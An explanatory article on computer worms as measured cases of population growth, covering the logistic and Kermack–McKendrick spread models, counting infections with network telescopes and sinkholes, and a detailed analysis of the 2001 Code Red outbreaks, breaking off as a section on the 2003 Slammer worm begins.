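# Computer worms as measured cases of digital population growth and saturation

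## How a worm's population grows and how it is counted

A computer worm is a program that spreads across a network by copying itself to other machines without human action. A machine that can carry a copy is called a host. Each copy makes more copies, so an outbreak is a population of digital replicators. The copies send network traffic as they spread, which lets outsiders measure how fast the population grows, when it levels off and how it declines.

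A computer virus copies itself too, but it needs a person to open an infected file or start a computer from an infected disk. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, use this need for human intervention to distinguish viruses from worms. It also slowed the spread of viruses in the floppy-disk era. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, followed incidents among several hundred thousand office PCs for six years and found that a virus took months or years to become widespread. The first malicious worm to do widespread harm needed only hours. Robert T. Morris released it at 18:00 on 2 November 1988, and shortly after midnight a Harvard user was warning others as Sun and VAX computers across the United States slowed to a halt.

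### Infection, patching and random scanning

Many programs, such as web servers, listen for connections from the network. If such a program has a certain kind of flaw, a carefully built message can make the machine run code that the sender chose. A worm infects a machine by sending it such a message. The machine then runs its own copy of the worm and starts looking for other machines to infect.

A patch is a corrected version of the flawed program, and a patched machine cannot catch the worm. Rebooting clears a worm that lives only in memory, but the flaw remains, so the machine can catch the worm again minutes later. The vulnerable pool, N, is the number of hosts that a given worm can infect. It excludes machines that do not run the flawed program and machines behind a firewall that blocks the connection.

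A randomly scanning worm searches for hosts in the pool by picking an address at random, trying to infect whatever is there, and picking again. Under IPv4, the older and still common addressing system of the internet, an address is a 32-bit number, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, addresses. Nearly every attempt fails, because the address is unused or the machine there lacks the flaw. With a pool of one million hosts, about one attempt in 4,300 reaches a member of the pool, so the worm compensates by making many attempts. The number of addresses that one infected host tries per unit of time is its scan rate, written s.

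### The logistic model

The standard description of such an outbreak is the random constant spread model, which Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) presented in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* and first fitted to the Code Red worm of July 2001. Staniford (2001) posted an early version, in *Code-Red*, to a security mailing list on the night of that outbreak, warning that the mathematics was done hastily and late at night.

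Let a be the share of the pool that carries the worm at time t. The number of infected hosts is then N times a. Let K be the compromise rate: the number of new hosts that one infected host infects per hour while nearly all of the pool is still uninfected. Later in the outbreak some of the worm's hits land on hosts that already carry it, and those hits achieve nothing. The wasted share is a, so each infected host adds only K(1 − a) new hosts per hour. Over a short time dt the whole population therefore adds

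N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt

and dividing both sides by N dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation. While a is tiny, 1 − a is almost 1, and growth is exponential. As a approaches 1, almost no machines are left to infect, and growth stops.

To solve the equation, move everything that contains a to one side, so that da / [a(1 − a)] = K dt. Integrating both sides gives

ln [a / (1 − a)] = K (t − T)

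where T is the constant of integration. Solving for a gives the form that Staniford and his co-authors print:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

At t = T the exponent is zero and a is one half, so T is the time when half of the pool is infected. Changing T shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape, and K sets how steep the curve is.

In this model, the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts, a / (1 − a), grows exponentially at the same rate K throughout the outbreak. Each infected host keeps scanning at the same rate, and the number of infected hosts levels off only because the uninfected ones run out.

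### What sets the compromise rate

One random scan hits a member of the pool with probability N / 2^32. A host that makes s scans per hour therefore makes

K = s N / 2^32

hits per hour. The same formula appears, with other letters, in Chen, Gao and Kwiat, in *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, and in Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*. A simulation offers a check on it. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that made 10 scans a second in a pool of 300,000 machines, and the logistic curve that matched the result had K = 2.6 per hour. The formula gives 2.5.

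For a randomly scanning worm, the number of vulnerable machines, N, affects the speed of the outbreak as well as its ceiling. K contains N, because each scan is more likely to find a victim in a larger pool, as the same authors note when they discuss widely installed software. Their remark that the speed depends only on K and not on N holds if K stays fixed while N changes. Patching half of the pool before a worm appears halves both the number of machines it can infect and the rate at which it infects them.

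### Doubling time

Early in an outbreak the infected population grows as e^(Kt). It has doubled when e^(Kt) equals 2, so the doubling time is

ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K

Early in the outbreak, 1/K is the average time between the infections one host causes. The population doubles in less time than that because newly infected hosts also spread the worm while the older ones continue to do so. If K is 1 per hour, each host infects another about once an hour, but the population doubles every 42 minutes and grows by a factor of 2.7 in an hour.

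Published figures sometimes confuse the doubling time with 1/K, where K is the compromise rate. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, their first analysis of the 2003 Slammer worm, Moore, Paxson and colleagues equate a compromise rate of 7 per minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, 1/K is 8.6 seconds and the doubling time is 5.9 seconds. They also give Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes. Moore and colleagues' Code Red case study used a rate of 1.6 per hour, for which 1/K is close to 37 minutes but the doubling time is 26 minutes. Confusing the two overstates the doubling time by a factor of 1.44. This hardly matters when comparing worms whose speeds differ a hundredfold, but the error compounds in projections over many doublings.

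### Example – a worm with a pool of one million hosts

A hypothetical worm starts from a single host in a pool of 1,048,576 (2^20). Each infected host makes 4,096 scans an hour, a little more than one a second. K is therefore 4,096 × 1,048,576 / 2^32, or exactly 1 per hour, and the doubling time is 41.6 minutes.

| Doubling times elapsed | Hours | Infected hosts | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
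| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 10.4 | 31,800 | 3% |
| 18 | 12.5 | 209,700 | 20% |
| 20 | 13.9 | 524,300 | 50% |
| 22 | 15.2 | 838,900 | 80% |
| 25 | 17.3 | 1,016,800 | 97% |
| 30 | 20.8 | 1,047,600 | 99.9% |

At its initial growth rate, the population would fill the pool in twenty doubling times. Growth slows over the last few doublings, so after that time the population has doubled only nineteen times and half the pool is still free. The population keeps growing toward the size of the pool but never quite completes the twentieth doubling.

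For the first ten hours, the worm has infected less than 3% of the pool, and an observer could easily miss it. Its share then grows from 20% to 80% in under three hours. New infections peak at the midpoint, at about 262,000 an hour. Staniford's group noticed the same slow start in the Code Red curve, where infecting the first 10,000 or so hosts took most of the total time.

If administrators patch half of the pool in advance, K falls to 0.5 per hour, the doubling time rises to 83 minutes, and the worm takes 26 hours to reach half of the smaller pool. If instead the pool stays at its original size and each host scans twice as fast, every time in the table halves and the maximum number of infected hosts stays the same.

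### Removal and the condition for growth

In real outbreaks, people clean, reboot, patch and unplug machines. The removal rate, d, is the share of infected hosts that these actions remove per unit of time. What happens next depends on whether a removed host can catch the worm again.

A reboot without a patch puts the host straight back among the uninfected members of the pool. Chen and colleagues set out the equation for this case, which in the notation used here is

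da/dt = K a (1 − a) − d a

While a is small, the right-hand side is close to (K − d) a, so the population grows only if K is larger than d, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (K − d). An infected host stays infected for a time 1/d on average and infects K/d others in that time, so the worm spreads if K/d is above one. Growth stops at a = 1 − d/K, where new infections and removals balance. In the example, a removal rate of 0.2 per hour lengthens the doubling time from 42 to 52 minutes and lowers the plateau from the whole pool to 80% of it. A removal rate above 1 per hour would end the outbreak.

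A patched host can no longer carry the worm or catch it again. The Kermack–McKendrick model, which epidemiologists have used for human disease since 1927, describes this kind of spread. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) explain how it works for computers in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*. The number of uninfected hosts can only fall, and the infected population grows only while that number stays above a critical size, which is d/K as a share of the pool. With the example's numbers, the infected population peaks when 20% of the pool is still uninfected. At that point about 48% of the pool carries the worm and the rest has recovered. The infected population then shrinks towards zero, even though the worm is as capable as it was on the first day. By the end, about 99% of the pool has carried the worm at some time, but never more than half of it at once.

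The worm model grew out of work on viruses at IBM. White and colleagues describe each virus by a birth rate and a death rate, and a virus goes extinct if its birth rate is lower than its death rate. In their simulation of 100 machines, a virus with a birth rate five times its death rate spread until the number of infected machines leveled off. One with a birth rate 10% below its death rate infected a few machines and vanished. Even a virus above the threshold, with a birth rate higher than its death rate, can die out by chance early on. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), another IBM paper, attributes the rarity of most known viruses partly to this threshold.

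The IBM researchers also attributed the slow growth of the viruses that did spread to locality. People swapped disks with the same few colleagues, so an infected machine soon had mostly infected neighbours, and growth could be as slow as linear. Random scanning avoids this limit because each copy picks every target from the whole internet, provided the copies pick independently. In a mailing-list post, Staniford analysed the case where every copy follows the same list of addresses in the same order. The later copies then only repeat the work of the first, and growth is linear.

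The simple equations treat a host as spreading the worm from the instant of contact, and they ignore cases where two scans hit the same host at once. Chen and colleagues built a discrete-step model to correct these inaccuracies. In a test with 10,000 machines, a birth rate of 5 per step and a death rate of 1, the older model levelled off at 8,000 infected machines and theirs at about 4,750. The gap is this large because the test assumes that infecting one machine takes as long as a host needs to find five victims. The two models nearly agree for a worm that infects a machine in about a second and finds one or two victims an hour.

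### What the model assumes

Staniford and his co-authors state their simplifications openly. Four of them matter for reading any measured outbreak:

- The pool is fixed. Nobody patches an uninfected machine during the outbreak, and no machine joins or leaves the network.
- Mixing is uniform. Any infected host can reach any other member of the pool with equal ease, so firewalls and private networks play no part.
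- Hosts are equal. K is the same for a home computer on a modem and a server on a fast line.
- There is no recovery. A host that catches the worm keeps it.

Assuming equal hosts causes less error than one might expect. Random scanning hits fast and slow machines alike, so in a large population the average scan rate can replace s without changing the shape of the curve. The assumption of uniform mixing fails for worms that scan nearby addresses more often, as two successors of Code Red did. The effect of this local scanning is not settled. Staniford's group judged it quite successful because it finds clusters of vulnerable machines and spreads the worm quickly behind a firewall. In Chen's model, however, such worms spread more slowly than those that scan at random.

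The other two assumptions fail later in an outbreak. In the first hours few people know about the worm, and removal is close to zero. Zou and colleagues argue that by the later hours of Code Red people were patching and filtering in earnest, and that the worm's own traffic was slowing routers, which slowed the worm. This congestion lowers K during the outbreak, which neither the logistic model nor the Kermack–McKendrick model allows. Slammer, which ran out of network bandwidth within minutes, is the extreme case. The early part of a curve therefore gives a fairly reliable estimate of K but a much less reliable estimate of how much of the pool the worm finally infected, because several different endings fit the same beginning.

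### Counting infected hosts with a network telescope

Researchers cannot inspect every internet address during an outbreak, so they measure a worm by the probes it sends to a network telescope, which is a block of unused addresses. Almost no legitimate traffic arrives there because the addresses host no genuine services, but a worm that scans at random will inevitably hit them. The telescope at the University of California, San Diego once held one in every 256 IPv4 addresses. CAIDA, the measurement group that runs it, reports on its page *The UCSD Network Telescope* that the telescope therefore received about one in 256 of a random worm's probes.

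If a telescope holds a share p of all addresses and I hosts carry the worm, it receives p × s × I probes per unit of time. With p and s constant, the rate of arriving probes rises and falls in step with I. A count of the distinct source addresses seen so far behaves quite differently, because a host enters that count only when one of its probes happens to land in the telescope. Moore and colleagues calculated the wait for a host that makes 10 scans a second:

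| Addresses in the telescope | Average wait for the first probe | Wait that covers 95% of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million (1 in 256) | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| 65,536 (1 in 65,536) | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 256 (1 in 16.8 million) | 19.4 days | 58 days |

The invented worm shows how badly a count of distinct addresses can mislead. Each infected host hits a telescope of 65,536 addresses once in 16 hours on average, which is longer than the worm takes to infect half of the pool. When it has infected half, or 524,000 hosts, the telescope receives about 33,000 probes an hour but has logged only about 42,000 distinct addresses. Seven hours later the pool is full, and probes have levelled off at about 65,500 an hour, correctly showing that the worm has stopped spreading. But the list of distinct addresses covers barely a third of the pool and will keep growing for days, so anyone who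 plotted it would think the worm was still spreading.

Simulations confirm this for realistic cases. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable hosts. The host count from a telescope covering 1 in 256 of all addresses matched the true curve, while the count from one covering 1 in 65,536 lagged behind it and lost the logistic shape. They could recover the model's parameters from probe counts with a telescope of only 256 addresses, but needed at least 32,768 addresses to do so from host counts. The simulated data were clean, and they warn that their first fits to host counts from real outbreaks were much worse.

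A running count of addresses has further faults over longer periods:

- It can never fall, so it hides recovery.
- Internet providers often give a machine a new address each time it connects, and the count then includes the machine again. Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red over about two weeks in August 2001, but no more than 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes.
- Many machines can share one public address through a router, and these appear as a single host.

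Restarting the count every hour avoids some of this. In the Code Red data that Zou and colleagues examined, the number of probes and the number of distinct sources seen each hour followed the same pattern.

Researchers cannot tell from the probe rate alone how many hosts there are, because many hosts scanning slowly produce the same traffic as a few scanning fast. Moore and colleagues show that s and N enter the expected probe count only as a product, so no amount of probe data can separate them. Researchers have to get s another way, such as by taking the worm's code apart or timing the probes of single hosts, or else use address counts to estimate the size of the population. The probe rate also stops tracking the population once the network is too full to carry the scans. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) observed in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the rate then goes flat while infections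 continue.

Telescopes have shrunk since these outbreaks because unused IPv4 addresses have become scarce. Degen, Kempen and colleagues report in *Through a Smaller Lens* that the San Diego telescope has lost about a third of its space in ten years and now covers 0.254% of IPv4, and that another large American telescope has lost 96% of its space. Coverage of 0.254% is still ample for observing worms of the Code Red type. The newer addressing system, IPv6, has 2^128 addresses, and substituting that number for 2^32 in the formula for K gives a rate of practically zero. A worm cannot search such a space at random, so it has to get addresses from another source, and a telescope made up of unused addresses may never receive its traffic.

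### Counting infected hosts with a sinkhole

Some worms make an infected machine contact a server for instructions or for a newer version of the worm. Defenders can receive these connections on a server of their own, called a sinkhole. This method suited the Conficker worm of 2008. According to CAIDA, its first two versions generated pseudo-random domain names and downloaded new code if they found a web server at one of them. Anyone who has worked out the procedure can compute the names in advance, register them, and log every machine that connects.

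Because a sinkhole does not depend on scanning, it can register a machine that has stopped spreading the worm or never scanned at random, and it can go on counting for years. It misses machines that are switched off or that a firewall blocks from reaching the server. Like a telescope, it counts addresses, so changing addresses inflate a total taken over weeks and shared addresses deflate it. Sinkhole figures for a single day are therefore closer to the number of infected machines than totals for a month, and two published counts of the same worm can differ several times over just because they cover periods of different length.

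## Code Red, 2001: logistic growth and a second outbreak after patching

In 2001 the Code Red worm spread among computers running Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server program. The same code caused worldwide outbreaks on 19 July and 1 August. Many owners patched their machines between the two outbreaks, so comparing them can show how much a worm slows when fewer machines are vulnerable.

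### The flaw, the patch and the first version

The security company eEye discovered that IIS did not check the length of certain requests, so an over-long request could make the server run the sender's code. Microsoft (2001) e-mailed a bulletin on 18 June that announced a patch for the flaw and urged administrators to install it immediately. Moore and colleagues date the patch to 26 June, eight days after this bulletin. Finley (2001), in *FW*, forwarded the e-mail to a mailing list on the afternoon of 18 June and mentioned having just fixed the problem. Owners had 24 days to patch before the first version of the worm appeared on 12 July, and 31 days before the version that spread worldwide.

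Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, and the flaw could be exploited even if the indexing feature it belonged to was not running.

Each copy of the worm ran about a hundred threads, or parallel strands of a program, and nearly all of them only tried addresses to find new hosts. The copies searched from the 1st to the 19th of each month, sent traffic to the White House website from the 20th, and were inactive after the 28th. The worm existed only in memory, so a reboot removed it.

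The first version of Code Red picked addresses to attack using random-looking numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. Version 1 had a fixed seed, so every infected host worked through the same hundred lists of addresses in the same order, and the number of infected hosts grew only linearly.

The effect of the fixed lists was visible in the San Diego telescope's data, where Moore and colleagues noticed that hosts infected with version 1 all probed the same 23 telescope addresses. They rebuilt the worm's number generator from its code, and it produced the same 23. The first three hosts to probe the telescope were not on any of the lists, so no other copy of the worm could have found them. Moore's group believes that whoever released the worm planted it on these machines, which appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts;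 Atlanta; and Foshan, China.

### Version 2 and the random seed

At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, computers infected with version 2 of the worm began to probe new addresses. This version used a random-number seed that varied from host to host. It infected more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours.

A rough calculation shows that the worm could spread much faster with random seeds than with a fixed one. Moore's group fitted a compromise rate of 1.6 new hosts per hour to version 2. At that rate, a single copy scanning new addresses finds about 270 hosts in a week. With a fixed seed, all the copies together find few more hosts than the leading copy would alone, although a faster machine can overtake the leader and speed up the spread. With random seeds, every new host finds another 1.6 per hour, and the worm goes from one host to half of a pool of 360,000 in eight hours.

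The two versions used the same flaw and appeared a week apart, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. Moore's group describes the seed as the only difference, but Staniford and colleagues report that version 2 also stopped defacing web pages. *Information Security* (Rhodes, 2001), testimony to Congress by the chief technologist of the US General Accounting Office, reports the same change. Version 1 replaced some home pages with a message that included the words "Hacked by Chinese", which alerted owners who saw it to a problem with their server. Without the message, infections may have lasted longer. But slower removal cannot turn linear growth into exponential growth, so the seed still explains the difference in scale.

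### Measuring the outbreak of 19 July

Moore and colleagues combined three sets of records:

- Until 16:30 UTC, a monitor recorded every packet sent to the San Diego telescope.
- After 16:30 they had only sampled traffic records from a campus router. The worm was congesting the campus network, and a filter that the university put in to relieve it also cut off the monitor.
- From 10:00, Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory recorded the probes that reached two of its networks, each with 65,536 addresses.

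The researchers counted a host as infected if it sent web server connection requests to at least two unused addresses. Requiring two addresses excluded most of the stray packets from denial-of-service attacks with forged source addresses. The day's total was 359,104 addresses. The researchers treat the running count as a lower bound because an infected host could go some time without probing a monitored network.

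*The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001), an earlier analysis of the same data, plots the three sources separately. The curve from the full monitor is the steepest. The sampled records and the much smaller Berkeley networks give slower curves, as expected when a telescope detects each host less often.

New infections peaked at about 2,000 hosts a minute, but nobody knows how long that rate lasted, because the monitor stopped collecting data at about the same time. The sampled records then have a gap from 16:51 to 17:21, and 7,700 hosts appear in a single minute when they resume. Spread over the half hour, this is only about 260 a minute, so many of the hosts infected during the gap had probably not yet appeared in the sampled records. Moore's group believes the true rate tapered smoothly between 16:30 and 18:00.

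### Growth rate and doubling time

From 11:00 to 16:30 the count grew exponentially. Moore and colleagues matched it with a logistic curve for a pool of N = 360,000 hosts, with a growth rate of K = 1.6 per hour and half of the pool infected at 16:00. The doubling time is ln 2 / 1.6 hours, or 26 minutes. This curve peaks at KN/4, or 2,400 new hosts a minute, reasonably close to the 2,000 that the telescope recorded.

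Staniford and colleagues fitted a different quantity from different data: the number of probes per hour that reached the Chemical Abstracts Service in the United States. They got K = 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. Their curve reaches its midpoint at about 16:54 UTC, nearly an hour later than the other curve. Some of this gap may arise because hourly totals cannot locate the midpoint very precisely.

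Two independent measurements that differ by 12% agree well by the standards of this field, but the difference would matter in a forecast. Over five and a half hours of exponential growth, K = 1.8 produces three times as many hosts as K = 1.6.

The scan rate gives another check on K, through the formula K = sN / 2^32, where s is the scan rate per host and N is the pool of vulnerable hosts. Moore's group observed about 11 probes a second from each infected host. With a pool of 360,000, that gives K = 3.3 per hour, twice the fitted value. Zou and colleagues note that each of the worm's 99 scanning threads waited up to 21 seconds for an answer. If nearly every attempt goes unanswered, a host tries 99/21, or 4.7, addresses a second, and K is 1.4 per hour. The observed 11 a second probably includes repeats, because computers normally resend a connection request that gets no reply, so one attempt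 can reach a telescope as two or three probes.

Chance also affects when an outbreak takes off. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the average outbreak had infected 55% of the pool, and 95 of the 100 had infected no more than 80%. If the worm happens to find a few more victims at the start, the whole curve shifts earlier, but K stays the same.

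### How close the worm came to saturation

The copies stopped spreading at midnight UTC, when the date changed to the 20th. Langdon (2001), in *Re*, an administrator's post written an hour later, reports that attacks suddenly dropped to practically zero as the date rolled over. So a timer ended the July outbreak, which raises the question of how much growth it prevented.

Staniford and colleagues conclude that the worm's midnight shutoff prevented little further spread. Probes had stopped increasing a few hours earlier, which in the logistic model means that the worm had already found most of the vulnerable servers. Zou and colleagues disagree, calculating that by 19:00 UTC it had infected only about 60% of the vulnerable servers online. Fewer than 359,000 infected addresses had appeared by then, so 60% implies a total of up to 600,000 vulnerable servers.

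Zou's group points to two facts that the logistic model cannot explain. Probes at two monitored networks fell steadily from 20:00 to midnight, but a logistic curve levels off without falling. In the data that Moore's group collected, more than 150,000 of the infected hosts had stopped sending probes before the timer took effect.

The count of silent hosts is weaker evidence than the fall in hourly probes, because Moore's group took a host's last observed probe as the time when it stopped. After 16:30 their coverage was much poorer, and the two Berkeley networks together would receive a probe from a host making 10 scans a second only about every 55 minutes. A host that scanned until midnight could easily have sent its last recorded probe at 22:30. The fall in hourly probes does not depend on when each host was last seen, and it shows that fewer hosts were active or that they were scanning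 more slowly.

The worm's thread timing gives a rough independent estimate of the pool. If each host tried at least 4.7 addresses a second, a K of 1.6 to 1.8 per hour requires a pool of no more than about 405,000 to 455,000. The 359,000 counted addresses would then be 79% to 89% of it. If some hosts were slow or partly blocked, the pool would be larger and the share smaller. On this estimate, the worm was well past the midpoint but had not infected every host it could reach. Moore and Shannon likewise judged that growth was slowing but that the worm would have infected more hosts if it had kept running past midnight.

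### The two-factor model

Zou and colleagues built the two-factor worm model to explain the late decline. One factor is human countermeasures, which remove both infected and uninfected machines from the outbreak. The other is an infection rate that falls as the worm's traffic overloads the network.

Let i be the share of the pool that is infected now, r the share that has been infected and then removed, and q the share that owners have protected before the worm arrived. The uninfected and still vulnerable share is u = 1 − i − r − q. The model is then

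di/dt = K(t) i u − d i

dr/dt = d i

dq/dt = m u (i + r)

K(t) = K₀ (1 − i)³

The term d i removes infected hosts, as in the Kermack–McKendrick model. The equation for q describes people patching or filtering uninfected machines, which they do faster as the worm infects more hosts because more of them have heard of it. The last equation reduces the compromise rate K as infections rise. With 30% of the pool infected at once, K falls to about a third of its starting value.

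The infected population shrinks once u drops below d/K(t). This threshold is fixed in the Kermack–McKendrick model, but here it rises as K falls. With the values that Zou's group chose (K₀ = 0.8 and d = 0.05 per unit of model time), the threshold starts at 6% of the pool and reaches 18% when 30% is infected. The decline can therefore begin while many machines are still uninfected. The model reproduces the number of active sources observed each hour from noon to midnight, including the fall after 20:00, which the logistic curve does not show.

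The model from Zou's group has more adjustable parameters than the logistic model, so it can fit the data more easily. The group chose the removal rate, the patching rate, the initial infection rate and the exponent 3 to match the data, and they say that a forecast would need some way to find these values beforehand. Their evidence for congestion is indirect. One major router vendor reported that scans of random addresses filled the memory of some routers and made them restart, but nobody measured how much each host's scanning slowed.

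The removal rate also looks high for patching alone. The model's early growth rate is 0.75 per time unit, so a unit must last a little under half an hour to match the measured growth. The chosen removal rate then means about 11% of infected hosts dropped out every hour and stayed out. Some of their owners must have only rebooted them, and those machines could catch the worm again.

Working hours may account for part of the decline. When Moore and colleagues sorted the August infections by local time, the number of active hosts rose sharply at about eight in the morning and fell in the afternoon and evening as people shut down their computers. The United States had 44% of the infected hosts on 19 July, and that day's decline began at 20:00 UTC, four in the afternoon in New York and late evening in Europe. The two-factor model has no term for computers being shut down after work, so its estimates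 of patching and congestion may include some of this effect.

### The return on 1 August

The worm's built-in schedule allowed it to spread again from 1 August. Two days earlier, claffy (2001) warned network operators in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* that 100,000 to 300,000 machines would be infected again within a few hours of the restart.

According to Staniford and colleagues, hosts with wrong clocks kept the worm alive after 19 July. Its return therefore did not depend on the dormant copies, and Rhodes cites tests in which a dormant copy could not be restarted. Very few active hosts may have been enough to restart the outbreak. New infections peaked between 14:00 and 16:00 UTC, and extending a logistic curve with the August growth rate back from that peak to midnight gives fewer than ten hosts. This estimate is rough, because an error of one hour in the time of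 the peak changes it by a factor of two. It still shows that an almost complete die-off gives little protection while many hosts are still vulnerable.

Claffy's range for the number of hosts proved right, but the worm took most of the day to reach it. Early on 1 August, *Code Red Worm Squirms Quietly* (Olavsrud, 2001) reported little sign of the predicted meltdown. Staniford's group fitted K = 0.7 per hour to the day's probes, which gives a doubling time of 59 minutes. Staniford had estimated the rate while growth was still exponential. In a post that evening, quoted in *RE* (Williams, 2001), he described using the estimate to predict roughly when the worm would saturate and how large the outbreak would be compared with July. This is a rare use of the logistic model to forecast an outbreak in progress.

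Because the code was unchanged, a lower K should mean a smaller pool. How much smaller depends on the measurement:

| Evidence | Result on or just before 1 August | Implied size compared with July |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (Staniford and colleagues) | K of 0.7 per hour, against 1.8 | 39% |
| Peak of new infections (calculated from Moore and colleagues) | 29,710 in an hour, against 120,000 to 144,000 | 45% to 50% |
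| Patching survey (Moore and colleagues) | 32% of responding machines patched | 68% |
| Addresses infected by the end of the day (Moore and colleagues) | 275,000, against 359,000 | 77% |

The row on peak infections uses the logistic formula KN/4, where N is the size of the pool. K is proportional to N, so the peak is proportional to N², and a peak about a quarter as high implies a pool about half as large. The July range runs from the observed peak of 2,000 infections a minute to the fitted curve's peak of 2,400.

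The growth rate probably understates the number of vulnerable machines. K also depends on the scan rate, and by August some internet providers were temporarily blocking web traffic to and from their customers. An infected machine behind such a block wastes its scans, which lowers K even if no one has patched. Time of day matters too, because the July worm grew during the working day in Europe and the American morning, while the August worm began at midnight UTC, when many office computers in both places were off.

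The survey, by contrast, overstates the pool. Moore's group could tell whether a machine was patched only if it answered, and many did not. 81% of attempts to reach customers of the German provider t-dialin.net timed out, and America Online's addresses either timed out or refused the connection. Some of these machines had new addresses, but others were behind a filter or no longer ran IIS. The latter had left the pool without being patched, so the true pool was smaller than 68%. For it to be 39%, about four in ten of the unpatched machines would have to have been out of the worm's reach.

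The count of 275,000 addresses is the least reliable guide to the size of the pool. It is a running total over a full day, so it includes machines that came online at different hours and some that reconnected under a new address. It also covers only the hosts the worm reached, which may not be the whole pool. The July worm may have missed part of the pool before its timer stopped it. The August total could then be 77% of July's even though the pool had shrunk by more than 23%.

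If the survey is right that 32% of the July hosts were patched, only 244,000 of those addresses were still vulnerable, yet 275,000 addresses carried the worm on 1 August. At least 31,000 of these must have been new, belonging either to machines that had changed address or to machines the July outbreak had missed. A pool of vulnerable machines about half its July size fits the growth data best.

### Patching before and after the return

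For the survey, Moore and colleagues picked 10,000 of the July addresses at random every day from 24 July to 28 August and tested whether each was still vulnerable. In the last week of July, owners patched about 1.5% of the machines a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's coming return. By the end of the month 32% were patched, which implies that roughly a fifth already had the patch when the survey began. Owners had therefore patched faster in the days just after the outbreak than in the last week of July, when warnings were at their peak.

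At 1.5% a day, patching was too slow to stop an outbreak in progress, since the number of machines infected by the August worm doubled in an hour. Patching worked by reducing the number of vulnerable machines before the worm returned, which lowered both the growth rate and the maximum number of infections.

After 1 August the share of hosts that were patched rose from 32% to 64%. Moore and colleagues estimated that most hosts took sixteen days to remove the flaw, and thousands had not patched after six weeks. The worm's return probably prompted many owners to patch, but a more dangerous worm using the same flaw appeared on 4 August, and the survey does not show how much each contributed.

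The response varied widely between countries:

| Country | Hosts infected on 19 July | Patched by 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11,918 | 66% |
| United States | 157,694 | 60% |
| Canada | 12,469 | 58% |
| Germany | 11,762 | 56% |
| Netherlands | 7,771 | 46% |
| Japan | 8,282 | 39% |
| Australia | 8,587 | 37% |
| South Korea | 37,948 | 20% |
| Taiwan | 15,124 | 15% |
| China | 18,141 | 13% |

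Moore's group saw a gap between English-speaking and other countries and called for better communication of threats. But Germany did far better than Australia, and Japan did slightly better, so language cannot be the whole explanation. Patching also varied with the type of owner. By the same date, 81% of the infected machines in the American .edu domain had the patch, compared with 56% in .com and 51% in .net, where many home connections are registered.

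Few of the infected machines seem to have been professionally run web servers. Among the hosts whose names revealed their purpose, home broadband and dial-up connections were far more common than web or mail servers. Moore's group also suspected from the daily rhythm that many were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Such users would have had little reason to patch it.

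### Code Red II competes for the same pool

The worm of 4 August contained the text "CodeRedII" but shared almost no code with Code Red. It exploited the same IIS flaw but could infect only Windows 2000, and it crashed servers running the older Windows NT. On infected machines it also opened a back door that let anyone who knew of it run commands.

Code Red II mostly scanned addresses close to its host's own. Half of its targets were drawn from the 16.8 million addresses that shared the first of the host address's four numbers, and three-eighths from the 65,536 that shared the first two. The remaining eighth were drawn at random from the whole internet. Each copy ran 300 scanning threads, or 600 if the system language was Chinese.

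The two worms could infect the same vulnerable machines, and Staniford and colleagues report that Code Red II suppressed Code Red for a while. Code Red II forced its host to reboot about a day after infection, which may partly explain the suppression, since a reboot wipes Code Red from memory. The machine remained vulnerable to both worms until somebody patched it. Alarm about the back door may also have led owners to patch, which removed hosts from both populations. Staniford and colleagues do not determine how the two worms interacted.

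Code Red II shut down on 1 October, as it was programmed to do. Code Red followed a monthly schedule with no end date, so it kept returning. Staniford's group found that it gained strength with each monthly appearance but could not explain why. One possible reason is that its competitor, Code Red II, had disappeared.

### Two million addresses and 143,000 active hosts

Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses between 2 and 16 August, 14 times the 143,000 seen in the busiest ten minutes. They tested whether changing addresses could explain the difference. For each small block of addresses, they compared the total number ever active with the largest number active within any two hours. In one group of blocks, the two figures were equal, so each infected machine had apparently kept its address. In the other, much larger group, the total was up to 15 times the two-hour maximum, as expected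 if a few infected machines repeatedly received new addresses from their internet provider. They concluded that address counts do not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours.

The lower figure is also inaccurate, because a ten-minute count leaves out infected office computers that are off for the night. The number of machines infected over the two weeks therefore lies somewhere between 143,000 and two million. After 4 August the count also includes both worms, because the telescope recorded only packet headers, which do not distinguish Code Red from Code Red II.

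Shared addresses cause an error in the opposite direction. Moore's group looked for them by searching for addresses that sent unusually many probes, but machines and connections varied so much in speed that only the most obvious cases stood out. The group also found 390 infected addresses from a range reserved for private networks, which suggests that the worm had also reached internal networks, where a telescope would miss most of its hosts.

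## SQL Slammer, 2003: doubling in seconds and the limit of bandwidth

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It infected machines running Microsoft's database program, SQL Server 2000, or its desktop edition. Like Code Red, it found them by trying random addresses. Code Red had taken most of a day to spread through the machines vulnerable to it, but Moore and colleagues estimate that Slammer infected more than 90% of its vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

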